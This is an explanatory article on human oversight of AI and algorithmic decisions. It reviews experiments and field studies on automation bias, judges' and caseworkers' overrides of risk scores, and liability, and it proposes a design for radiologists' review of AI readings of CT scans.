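Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that people working with AI did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. The loss occurred in tasks that involved making decisions, while results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Reviewing an AI's output is a decision task, so the average for oversight is probably worse than the overall figure.

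Their 2026 synthesis found the same kind of shortfall with generative AI, but in both analyses people with AI still did better than people without it. That could reassure a hospital that wants to help its doctors. If the hospital already has an AI that is more accurate than its doctors and wants to know whether the doctors make the AI safer, the comparison with the AI alone is more relevant.

### Which conditions went with correction

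The table shows what happened in several of the experiments when the machine was wrong. The measures differ, for instance because guessing gives 50% accuracy when there are only two possible answers, while the mammogram readers chose from several categories.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Result when the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% rated correctly |
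| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% rated correctly |
| Goulas and colleagues, harsh marks | Teachers who thought an algorithm had proposed the mark | 47% of the error removed |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | Medical students and doctors | 58.3% classified correctly |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed cases | Physicians with AI training | About 62% diagnosed correctly (estimate) |
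| Edakoth and colleagues, face recognition | Untrained volunteers who did not see the algorithm's decision | 79% to 91% of false matches rejected |

In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a good system's would be. The mammogram readers received wrong suggestions in 12 of 50 cases, and Qazi's physicians in three of six. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the same reviewers might catch a smaller share at work. But a doctor at work also has more information about the patient and more reason to be careful, which could raise the catch rate.

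The volunteers did best although they had no training, and they were the only people in the table who judged each case without seeing the machine's answer. They succeeded partly by being strict, and also rejected about a third of the true matches. But other experiments also suggest that evidence independent of the AI helps. The radiologists became more accurate when they had a clinical history the AI had not used, while the Swiss participants, who had only the same nine facts as the model, made its recommendations worse. A second opinion on the same evidence was less useful. The heart-sound participants who decided first often gave up their own judgement when the AI disagreed.

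Expertise helped most clearly when it concerned the task itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment rated 24.8% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, only slightly more than inexperienced radiologists and far fewer than very experienced ones. The heart-sound trial found no effect of experience, but it included only 11 experienced doctors and could easily have missed an effect. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, doctors made the same mistakes as members of the public had in an earlier version, so a medical qualification alone did not protect them.

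Familiarity with AI is a poor substitute for skill at the task. Qazi's physicians still followed wrong AI advice after their 20-hour course, although the trial had no untrained group and so can't show whether the course helped. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label clearly affected those who were confident with technology and those with postgraduate degrees, but had no clear effect on the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but schools have no reason from these results to expect their most enthusiastic AI users to be their best reviewers.

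Making an error visible helps only up to a point. The teachers could find the fair mark by counting the right answers on a checklist, but when the AI marked too harshly, they corrected only about half of the error. Participants in the heart-sound experiment accepted many wrong answers even though the sound and picture did not match. When reviewers cannot see an error, a large one is no easier to catch than a small one, as the experiment on predicting test results showed.

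## What overrides have done in courts, child protection and welfare offices

Researchers running an experiment know which advice is wrong because they planted the errors or asked experts for the right answer, but in a court or a welfare office, often nobody ever learns the right answer. Researchers have found ways around this, and their results range from judges who would have done better deciding at random to call screeners who corrected many of a faulty system's mistakes. Most of the systems they studied are simple statistical formulas, much older than current AI. Even the studies published in 2025 and 2026 use decisions made in 2022 or earlier.

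### When nobody learns the right answer

At a bail hearing, an American judge decides whether a defendant may go home until the trial. Many judges see a risk score, which predicts whether a released defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. If the algorithm recommends release but the judge overrides it and keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the override prevented a crime or jailed someone who would have caused no trouble. The result can be observed when a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm recommended detaining.

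Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, calculated the share of judges in one city who did worse than the algorithm under two extreme assumptions. The share was 98% if none of the detained defendants would have offended or missed court, and zero if all of them would have.

One solution is to give judges the score in a random selection of cases. Suppose 1,000 defendants appear with a score and 1,000 without. Because the groups are random, each contains about the same number of people who would offend if released, though nobody knows that number. If 150 released defendants offend in the group with scores and 170 in the group without, the judges with scores must have detained about 20 more would-be offenders. Similarly, if 640 released defendants do not offend in the group with scores and 650 in the group without, the scores led to ten more needless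 detentions. On balance, the scores prevented ten errors per 1,000 cases.

The other solution uses differences in how often judges release defendants. Where cases go to whichever judge is on shift, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, so the record of a judge who releases almost everyone shows how nearly the whole mix behaves after release. Researchers can plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who offend or miss court, then extend the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate what would happen if the court released everybody. Repeating the calculation for defendants below each risk score estimates what would happen if the court followed the algorithm.

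### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues used the second method on 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for factors such as age and earlier arrests, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release. The 12% figure includes defendants who stayed in jail because they could not pay the bail the judge had set.

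A judge who releases more people may see more of them offend simply because of that leniency. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 83% with the lowest risk scores.

On average, the judges' choices raised the share of released defendants who offended or missed court by 2.4 percentage points. At the average release rate, that is about 20 more people for every 1,000 defendants. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The defendants the judges released were slightly riskier than defendants as a whole, since 15.9% of them offended or missed court, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released.

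These shares are uncertain. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise for the city to know reliably which judges to trust.

The better 10% of judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. The two groups of judges had similar politics and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference was how they used information the algorithm lacked, such as the details of the charges or a note about mental illness. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings that a defendant was dangerous. In a survey, they also attached far more importance to demographic factors such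 as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money.

Unrelated cases also swayed the weaker judges. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next few shifts, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges' release rate did not drop in this way.

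### A Wisconsin judge with and without the score

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) gave a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, a risk assessment in about half of 1,891 first-arrest cases, chosen at random. The assessment used age and nine facts about criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The results come from interim data and cover only one judge, as a later study of child protection notes.

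The counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues imply that the judge overrode 48% of recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for release, close to the rates in the mid-Atlantic city. Seeing a recommendation made the judge about 6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, but did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong.

Following the assessment automatically would have led to worse decisions, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have offended. The judge's decisions were clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, also made less accurate decisions than the judge, but this is weak evidence about current models.

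The algorithm did better than judges in the mid-Atlantic study and worse than the judge in the Wisconsin study, partly because the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so a badly chosen cut-off could not count against the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations with the cut-off the county actually used, which led to recommendations for cash bail in 36% of cases, whereas the judge required it in 25%. In signal detection terms, the first comparison depends only on sensitivity, while the second also depends on the criterion. A score may rank defendants better than a judge does and still produce too many recommendations for bail. If so, the county could fix much of the problem by moving the cut-off, without relying on a judge to override thousands of recommendations one by one.

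### Overrides that pursue another goal

People sometimes override a score because they disagree about what the decision is for. Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people the score recommended for diversion.

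The scores influenced sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off, who were otherwise nearly alike. Those on the low-risk side were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

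Age accounts for part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher risk scores, but judges have long been more lenient with young offenders because they consider them less to blame. If the judges had always followed the recommendations, the chance of incarceration for young offenders would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it actually rose by 4. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people.

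A researcher who counts only reoffending would record leniency towards a 20-year-old who reoffends as a wrongful override, but a judge who believes that punishment should reflect blame would not see it as a mistake. This defence is much weaker for the mid-Atlantic bail judges, because the law there required them to consider only the risk of a new offence or a missed court date.

### When the child-protection scores were wrong

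The clearest field evidence of people correcting a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers who answer its child-protection hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be placed in foster care or be the subject of another call. They decide whether to send an investigator. If the score for foster placement is 18 or more, the tool labels an investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

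A fault then made database queries return zeros for parts of a family's history, so the tool sometimes displayed a miscalculated score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did up to December 2017.

Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to get an investigation whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' findings support the workers' choices. Among investigated families in the same 11 to 15 range, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

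Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families with the mandatory label and 57% of those given it by mistake. Some of the 57% may have needed an investigation anyway, since the county investigated about 45% of all calls. But the label probably also led to some unnecessary investigations.

The workers could do this because they had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. A worker trained only with the score might not have checked them.

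The workers may never have noticed that a score was wrong. A worker who listens to the call, reads the file and gives the score only some weight will depart from it more often when it is wrong, even without suspecting a fault. This protects individual families but doesn't get the software repaired. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but add that they might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

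### A trial with social workers in Colorado

Allegheny's workers coped well with wrong scores, but that doesn't show whether the tool made children safer. Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this in *Better Together?*, with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county whose families came to the agency's attention between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to choose which families to investigate. For a random half of households, they could also see a score based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency.

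Grimon and Mills avoided the missing-outcome problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower. That result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), so another trial might find a smaller effect or none.

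The teams visited more of the children who later turned out to have been at risk and fewer of those in better health, but they did not investigate more families overall or more families with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the teams no longer had to piece together a family's history because they had the score, so they could give more attention to what had recently changed.

The score had an obvious weakness because it did not use the current allegation. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse could receive a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. A family with a long history could receive a high score after a call that described nothing unlawful. Before the trial, the agency had trained its workers with examples like these, so they knew where the score was likely to mislead them.

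Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. The estimate comes from simulations because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone for any group of families. If the estimate is right, it shows the synergy that was missing from most of the laboratory experiments.

### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups with different rights to help. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, a clerk conducted a computer-based interview, and the computer gave each piece of data 0 to 8 points and calculated the person's group. The research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people fell into the first group, 65% into the second and 33% into the third, to which the job centres offered the least help.

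A clerk meeting the applicant could learn things that the fixed questions missed. For example, the question about the main obstacle to finding work allowed only 22 answers. But according to HIIG, the rules made it difficult to change a person's group. Local job centres kept to the results even though 44% of them called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, according to the government's own evaluation, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

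### Insurance claims denied in seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses an algorithm called PxDx to review claims. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (cited in InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). At that speed, 300,000 denials would take a doctor 100 hours. A later lawsuit alleges that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month (Axios, *AI lawsuits spread to health*, 2023).

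Cigna called the ProPublica report "misleading and inflammatory" and told the court that the plaintiffs misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

The case is still at an early stage, and no court has yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let some of the patients argue that Cigna had breached its duty to them, because its own terms required a doctor to assess whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News. The judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Two named plaintiffs remain after another left the case in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). That month, both sides proposed a timetable under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs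 can represent other patients (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The trial date was 30 November 2027.

Denied claims also have a missing-outcome problem, because a wrong denial usually comes to light only if the patient appeals. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. If that rate applied to the 300,000 denials, there would be about 600 appeals. Even if Cigna lost all of them, nobody would know how many of the other 299,400 denials were wrong.

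### Information, time and the cost of disagreeing

The table compares the officials' circumstances in five of the cases.

| Officials | Information beyond the score | Time | Obstacle to disagreeing | Effect of their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | Details of charges, notes on mental health and danger | Hearings under five minutes, with the decision usually made beforehand | Blame if a released defendant offends | Worse than the algorithm for about 90% of judges |
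| Allegheny call screeners | The call and the full records | Enough to open the records | Supervisor's approval to decline a "mandatory" investigation | Offset many wrong scores, mainly those that were too low |
| Colorado social workers | The current allegation and the team's knowledge | A few minutes per family | None | Probably better than the score alone |
| Polish clerks | A conversation with the applicant | Length of the interview | Rules that made changes difficult | Not measured |
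| Cigna doctors (as alleged) | None, if they did not open the file | 1.2 seconds | Having to open and read the file | Not measured |

Useful overrides seem to require information that the system lacks, but having that information isn't enough. The bail judges had plenty of it, and most used it badly. The child-protection workers had information that bore directly on the decision, such as an allegation made that morning.

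A few minutes can be enough if the official spends them on the right evidence. The Colorado teams had little time per family, but the score summarised the history and several people discussed the rest. Skill would not help a doctor who had 1.2 seconds, because reading the patient's name alone takes about that long.

The obstacle to overriding the tool in Allegheny was modest, and workers still declined a third of the investigations it marked as mandatory. Fear of blame is harder to see. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. The first mistake may reach the newspapers, but the second stays invisible to the public and researchers because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released.

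In Kentucky, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that the judges' behaviour changed even when the predicted risk did not, so they had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame if the decision turned out badly. If so, some judges who follow an algorithm already held the same view but had been afraid to act on it, and a court would be wrong to count their agreement as automation bias.

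## Designing the review so that people can disagree

Allegheny County's call screeners could correct wrong risk scores because they had other evidence and time to use it. Nobody had arranged those conditions to guard against a software fault, but an organisation can create them on purpose. It has to decide what reviewers see and in what order, how much time and authority they get, what happens to them if they disagree and are wrong, and how they stay skilled enough to notice errors.

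### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who sees only the AI's account of a case has nothing to compare it with. If a benefits officer's screen reads "refuse: income above the limit", the officer can check the comparison with the limit but needs the payslip to check whether the system read it correctly.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a way to make the source material easier to use. The AI showed clinicians other chest X-rays labeled with the diagnosis it suggested, and they judged for themselves whether the patient's X-ray looked similar. If the AI suggests pneumonia but the pneumonia images look quite different from the patient's, the doctor has a reason to doubt the diagnosis. Clinicians became more accurate, especially radiologists who were unsure of their own reading.

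The evidence that explanations of the AI's reasoning help is weaker. When Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians biased advice, explanations did not significantly help them. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients in written cases. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. But the EDPS also cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that simple explanations of difficult tasks can reduce automation bias.

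These results are compatible if an explanation helps only when it makes an error easier to check. A reviewer can verify "Savings above the limit" in seconds if it comes with a link to the bank statement. A coloured patch on a brain scan shows which area the tool relied on, but the radiologist still has to decide whether there is blood. Explanations also tend to describe how a system handles routine cases, as the EDPS points out, and reveal little about the unusual cases where it is most likely to fail.

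A display can instead show reviewers how reliable the AI is. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this with 272 people recruited online. Participants used facts such as a person's age, education and working hours to judge whether that person earned more than $80,000. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more for a bonus and learned the right answer after each one. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

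| What participants saw besides the facts | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the 80% figure and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Knowing the overall accuracy didn't help participants tell which eight predictions were wrong. To calculate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes. The second model sorted people into groups, and the display showed the share of each group that the AI had classified correctly.

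Both kinds of case-by-case information could also mislead people. The researchers had chosen the eight errors so that the display gave a warning for four and looked reassuring for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, participants had 39% lower odds of following a wrong prediction when shown a low confidence score, and 45% lower odds when shown low accuracy on similar people. But when the display was reassuring, the odds nearly tripled with confidence scores and nearly doubled with accuracy on similar people. These effects largely cancelled out. Most of the improvement came from participants accepting correct predictions more readily, so the displays lowered the wrongful override rate without clearly raising the catch rate.

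*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney et al., 2026) recommends showing doctors similar-case accuracy and says it is especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The original experiment gives that claim little support. Similar-case accuracy misled people somewhat less than confidence scores did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people still followed confident errors more often than when they had no reliability information. A hospital would also have to calculate the figure from its own past cases, and it may have too few for a rare condition.

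A warning from outside the system may be more useful. In the earlier nudge trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three language models from different families rated each ChatGPT recommendation, and a traffic light showed their average rating. The 72 physicians differed both in whether they saw the light and in whether they were told ChatGPT's general accuracy, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The improvement of 7.6 points is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The light will show green for a wrong recommendation if all three models make the same mistake.

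Organisations can also warn reviewers about the AI's known weaknesses. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports an image task in which people could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart without AI, but did worse when they saw the AI's predictions. Describing where the AI failed removed that loss. Similar descriptions did not change overall accuracy on satellite images, so organisations should test their warnings before relying on them.

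### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*Cognitive forcing* means making people think a case through before they can accept a machine's answer. The simplest way is to require their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, and de Jong and colleagues reported the same in 2025 for deliberately incomplete explanations (both cited by Schlicker and colleagues).

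But people who commit to an answer can still abandon it. In a skin-cancer task described in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants were right in 53% of cases before seeing the AI's answer and 67% afterwards, still worse than the AI alone. Their accuracy rose on every case the AI got right and fell on every case it got wrong.

The 2026 heart-sound trial found no overall benefit from judging first either. In the last block, when all the AI's answers were wrong, participants who judged first ended up 52.1% correct, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers, so anyone in the judge-first group who disagreed with the AI in that block was right and only had to keep their first answer. Each group had just 24 people, so judging first may not be worse.

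Several differences might explain why the technique failed there. Schlicker and colleagues suggested that the AI's advertised accuracy may have made participants doubt themselves, and giving a first answer does little to protect people's judgment if they trust the AI more than themselves. Participants also had no new evidence to settle a disagreement, because they could only replay the same recording. Finally, the AI's performance was collapsing. A technique could help people catch occasional mistakes by a stable system and still fail when almost every answer is wrong.

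A larger trial tested both orders using an AI that was usually right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI went first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored about as well alone as the doctors did with it, so following it usually helped. The trial is therefore weak evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

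It did show that a chatbot's second opinion may not be independent if the doctor answers first. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The most likely reason is that the doctor's answer influenced the AI. An organisation that wants two opinions should generate the AI's answer before the doctor submits anything, and hide it until the doctor has answered.

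Judging first is more promising if a disagreement leads to further investigation. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a sentencing system in which judges enter their reasoning before they see the risk score, and the system prompts them to reconcile the two if they diverge. Similarly, a radiologist who disagrees with the tool about a scan could look up the patient's symptoms or ask a second radiologist who has seen neither answer. The radiologist would then have better grounds for deciding than the tool's reputation.

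### Time, workload and authority

Evidence on the screen helps little if the reviewer has no time to read it or no power to act on it. The EDPS lists common assumptions about oversight that often prove false. Five concern the reviewer's position, and the EDPS illustrates each with a case.

| Mistaken assumption | What happened | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | In 2020, an algorithm gave about 40% of students in England lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisers had no power to change how it was applied. | State in writing who can change or suspend the output |
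| They have a workable way to override | Polish job-centre staff had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. | Let the reviewer change the result directly, without a manager's permission |
| They know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a tool that assessed the risk of partner violence. | Train them on cases the system got wrong |
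| They are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018. | Give them active work and check their attention |
| They intend to protect the people affected | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme issued debt notices without proper review, under targets for volume. | Remove targets that reward speed or agreement |

The remedies can conflict. Letting a reviewer override without permission makes both good and bad overrides easier, as the bail judges demonstrated. A second opinion on high-stakes overrides is a reasonable check if approving the AI's output in an equally serious case also requires one. If only disagreement needs a supervisor's signature, a tired reviewer has a reason to agree with the AI.

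The time allowed for a review should depend on the judgement it requires. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows a driving offence. If a department times only the easier task, its quota will leave too little time for the harder one.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed twelve experienced graders who had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer, then realised that they could not finish. Some felt bored or useless. One grader concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and had a better experience. Reviewers who can choose which answers to check may therefore look for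 the errors they like correcting and neglect the others.

The graders then designed their own interfaces on paper. They wanted to sort answers by the AI's confidence, see borderline fails in a separate area, and discuss odd cases with colleagues. Two of the four groups left out the "accept" button so reviewers would not feel obliged to regrade every answer. One group also separated finding errors from fixing them.

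Faas and colleagues did not test whether these designs catch more errors, and some would suit other work badly. Sorting by confidence hides the confident errors that misled people in the income experiment, so reviewers should also see a random selection of high-confidence cases. Leaving out the "accept" button makes sense for someone auditing a batch of marks, but in a benefits office where a person must decide every claim, it would mean that not responding counts as approval. Accepting and overriding should take similar effort there, for example by requiring one sentence of reasons for either.

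### Who takes the blame

Reviewers may still follow advice they doubt if disagreeing could get them fired or sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Participants sided with the patient 72.9% of the time if an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. The share was 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed and just over 56% if there was no AI, according to *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025).

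In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of participants sided against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the two experiments had 652 and 682 participants. The participants read only short descriptions, so real juries with expert witnesses might decide differently. Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents.

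In every version, the radiologist had missed something that was there, so the legal pressure discourages doctors from rejecting an AI's alarm. It doesn't similarly discourage them from reporting a bleed the AI has missed, because reporting a suspicious area usually leads only to another test. A hospital could expect its radiologists to accept more false alarms, which would lead to more unnecessary scans, but to catch the same share of the bleeds the AI misses.

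Jurors were more lenient towards radiologists when they learned the AI's error rates. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that, in a study of 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, but 53% faulted one who read it both before and after the flag. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect doctors who disagree with the AI from blame, even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

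In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws that protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Broad protection would make it safer for clinicians to disagree with the AI, but also to approve its output without checking it. A narrower rule could protect only clinicians who recorded their own reading of the case and their reasons.

The problem extends beyond medicine. The researcher M. C. Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Htin gives the example of the 2018 Uber crash, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver had been distracted, but the EDPS notes that US accident investigators also criticised Uber's design for not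 ensuring that the driver paid attention. Social workers may similarly be blamed for ignoring the data if they override a score and a child is hurt, or for discrimination if they follow a biased score.

Htin analyses responsibility with a formula from American negligence law. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose a proper reading costs $20 of a radiologist's time and removes a one-in-1,000 risk of a $100,000 loss. P × L is $100, which is more than $20, so skipping the reading is negligent. But if the hospital allows only 12 seconds per scan, only the hospital can take the precaution. Htin would therefore hold organisations negligent if they put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities. When their system causes an unexplained harm, developers would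 have to show that they had followed recognised safety standards.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

A reviewer with time, evidence and legal protection still has to recognise a wrong answer, and automation makes that harder. As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), designers install a machine because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator cannot follow each step in real time, so can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

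Bainbridge also saw that operators get their skill from doing the job. Once a machine takes over, they practise less, yet they still have to step in for the cases it can't handle, which are often the hardest. A radiologist who has spent five years only confirming a tool's readings may be less able to spot its mistakes than when the tool was introduced.

A 2025 study of colonoscopy, *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that such a loss can happen quickly. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covered 1,443 procedures and 19 doctors.

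The study was observational and compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for that reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could also lower the detection rate. The Hospitalist reports that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. This surprised the researchers, who took it as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But some centres probably started high partly by chance, and their rates would have tended to fall anyway.

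*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence in the other direction. In this retrospective study of only six doctors, those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those who had trained without it. AI might help beginners learn what to look for while making experienced doctors less watchful, but neither study is strong enough to establish that.

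The usual remedy is regular work without the system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, compares this to the rule that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Nobody knows how much practice a radiologist or benefits officer needs, and if the system improves accuracy, working without it means more mistakes. For example, if radiologists make mistakes on 5% of scans without the tool and 3% with it, reading 1,000 scans a year without it would produce 20 extra wrong reports.

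A hospital can avoid most of that harm by having radiologists read the scan unaided and then see the tool's answer before they sign. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first may preserve skill, although it takes longer. Using old scans with known outcomes puts no patient at risk. These scans should include cases the tool got wrong, because research cited by the EDPS found that experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias.

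### A specification for the CT scan

The following design applies to scans that the hospital has decided a radiologist should check. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **First reading.** The radiologist opens the images, earlier scans and referral notes, and records a reading before the tool's answer appears. The tool may move urgent scans up the queue, but it produces its reading without access to the radiologist's.
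2. **Display.** The screen then shows the tool's reading, the region it marked, and its accuracy on similar past scans at this hospital, with the number of scans behind that figure. A list of known weaknesses is one click away.
3. **Disagreement.** Neither answer is the default. The radiologist checks the images and notes again. If the conflict remains, a second radiologist reads the scan without seeing either answer. If waiting would be dangerous, doctors treat the patient as though the more serious reading were right.
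4. **Reasons.** The radiologist writes one sentence when overriding the tool, and also when giving up the first reading to follow it.
5. **Workload.** A reading takes four minutes, and a tenth of scans need another six minutes because of a disagreement. That averages 4.6 minutes, so a seven-hour shift has room for at most 91 scans, before breaks. The hospital sets no target for agreement with the tool.
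6. **Responsibility.** The hospital keeps both readings, the reasons and the time available. After a mistake, its investigation covers the workload, the display and the tool as well as the radiologist. Its written policy protects overrides made in good faith.
7. **Practice.** Each month, radiologists read a set of old scans without the tool, including some it got wrong. The hospital also plants known errors in ordinary work to find out whether they still catch them.

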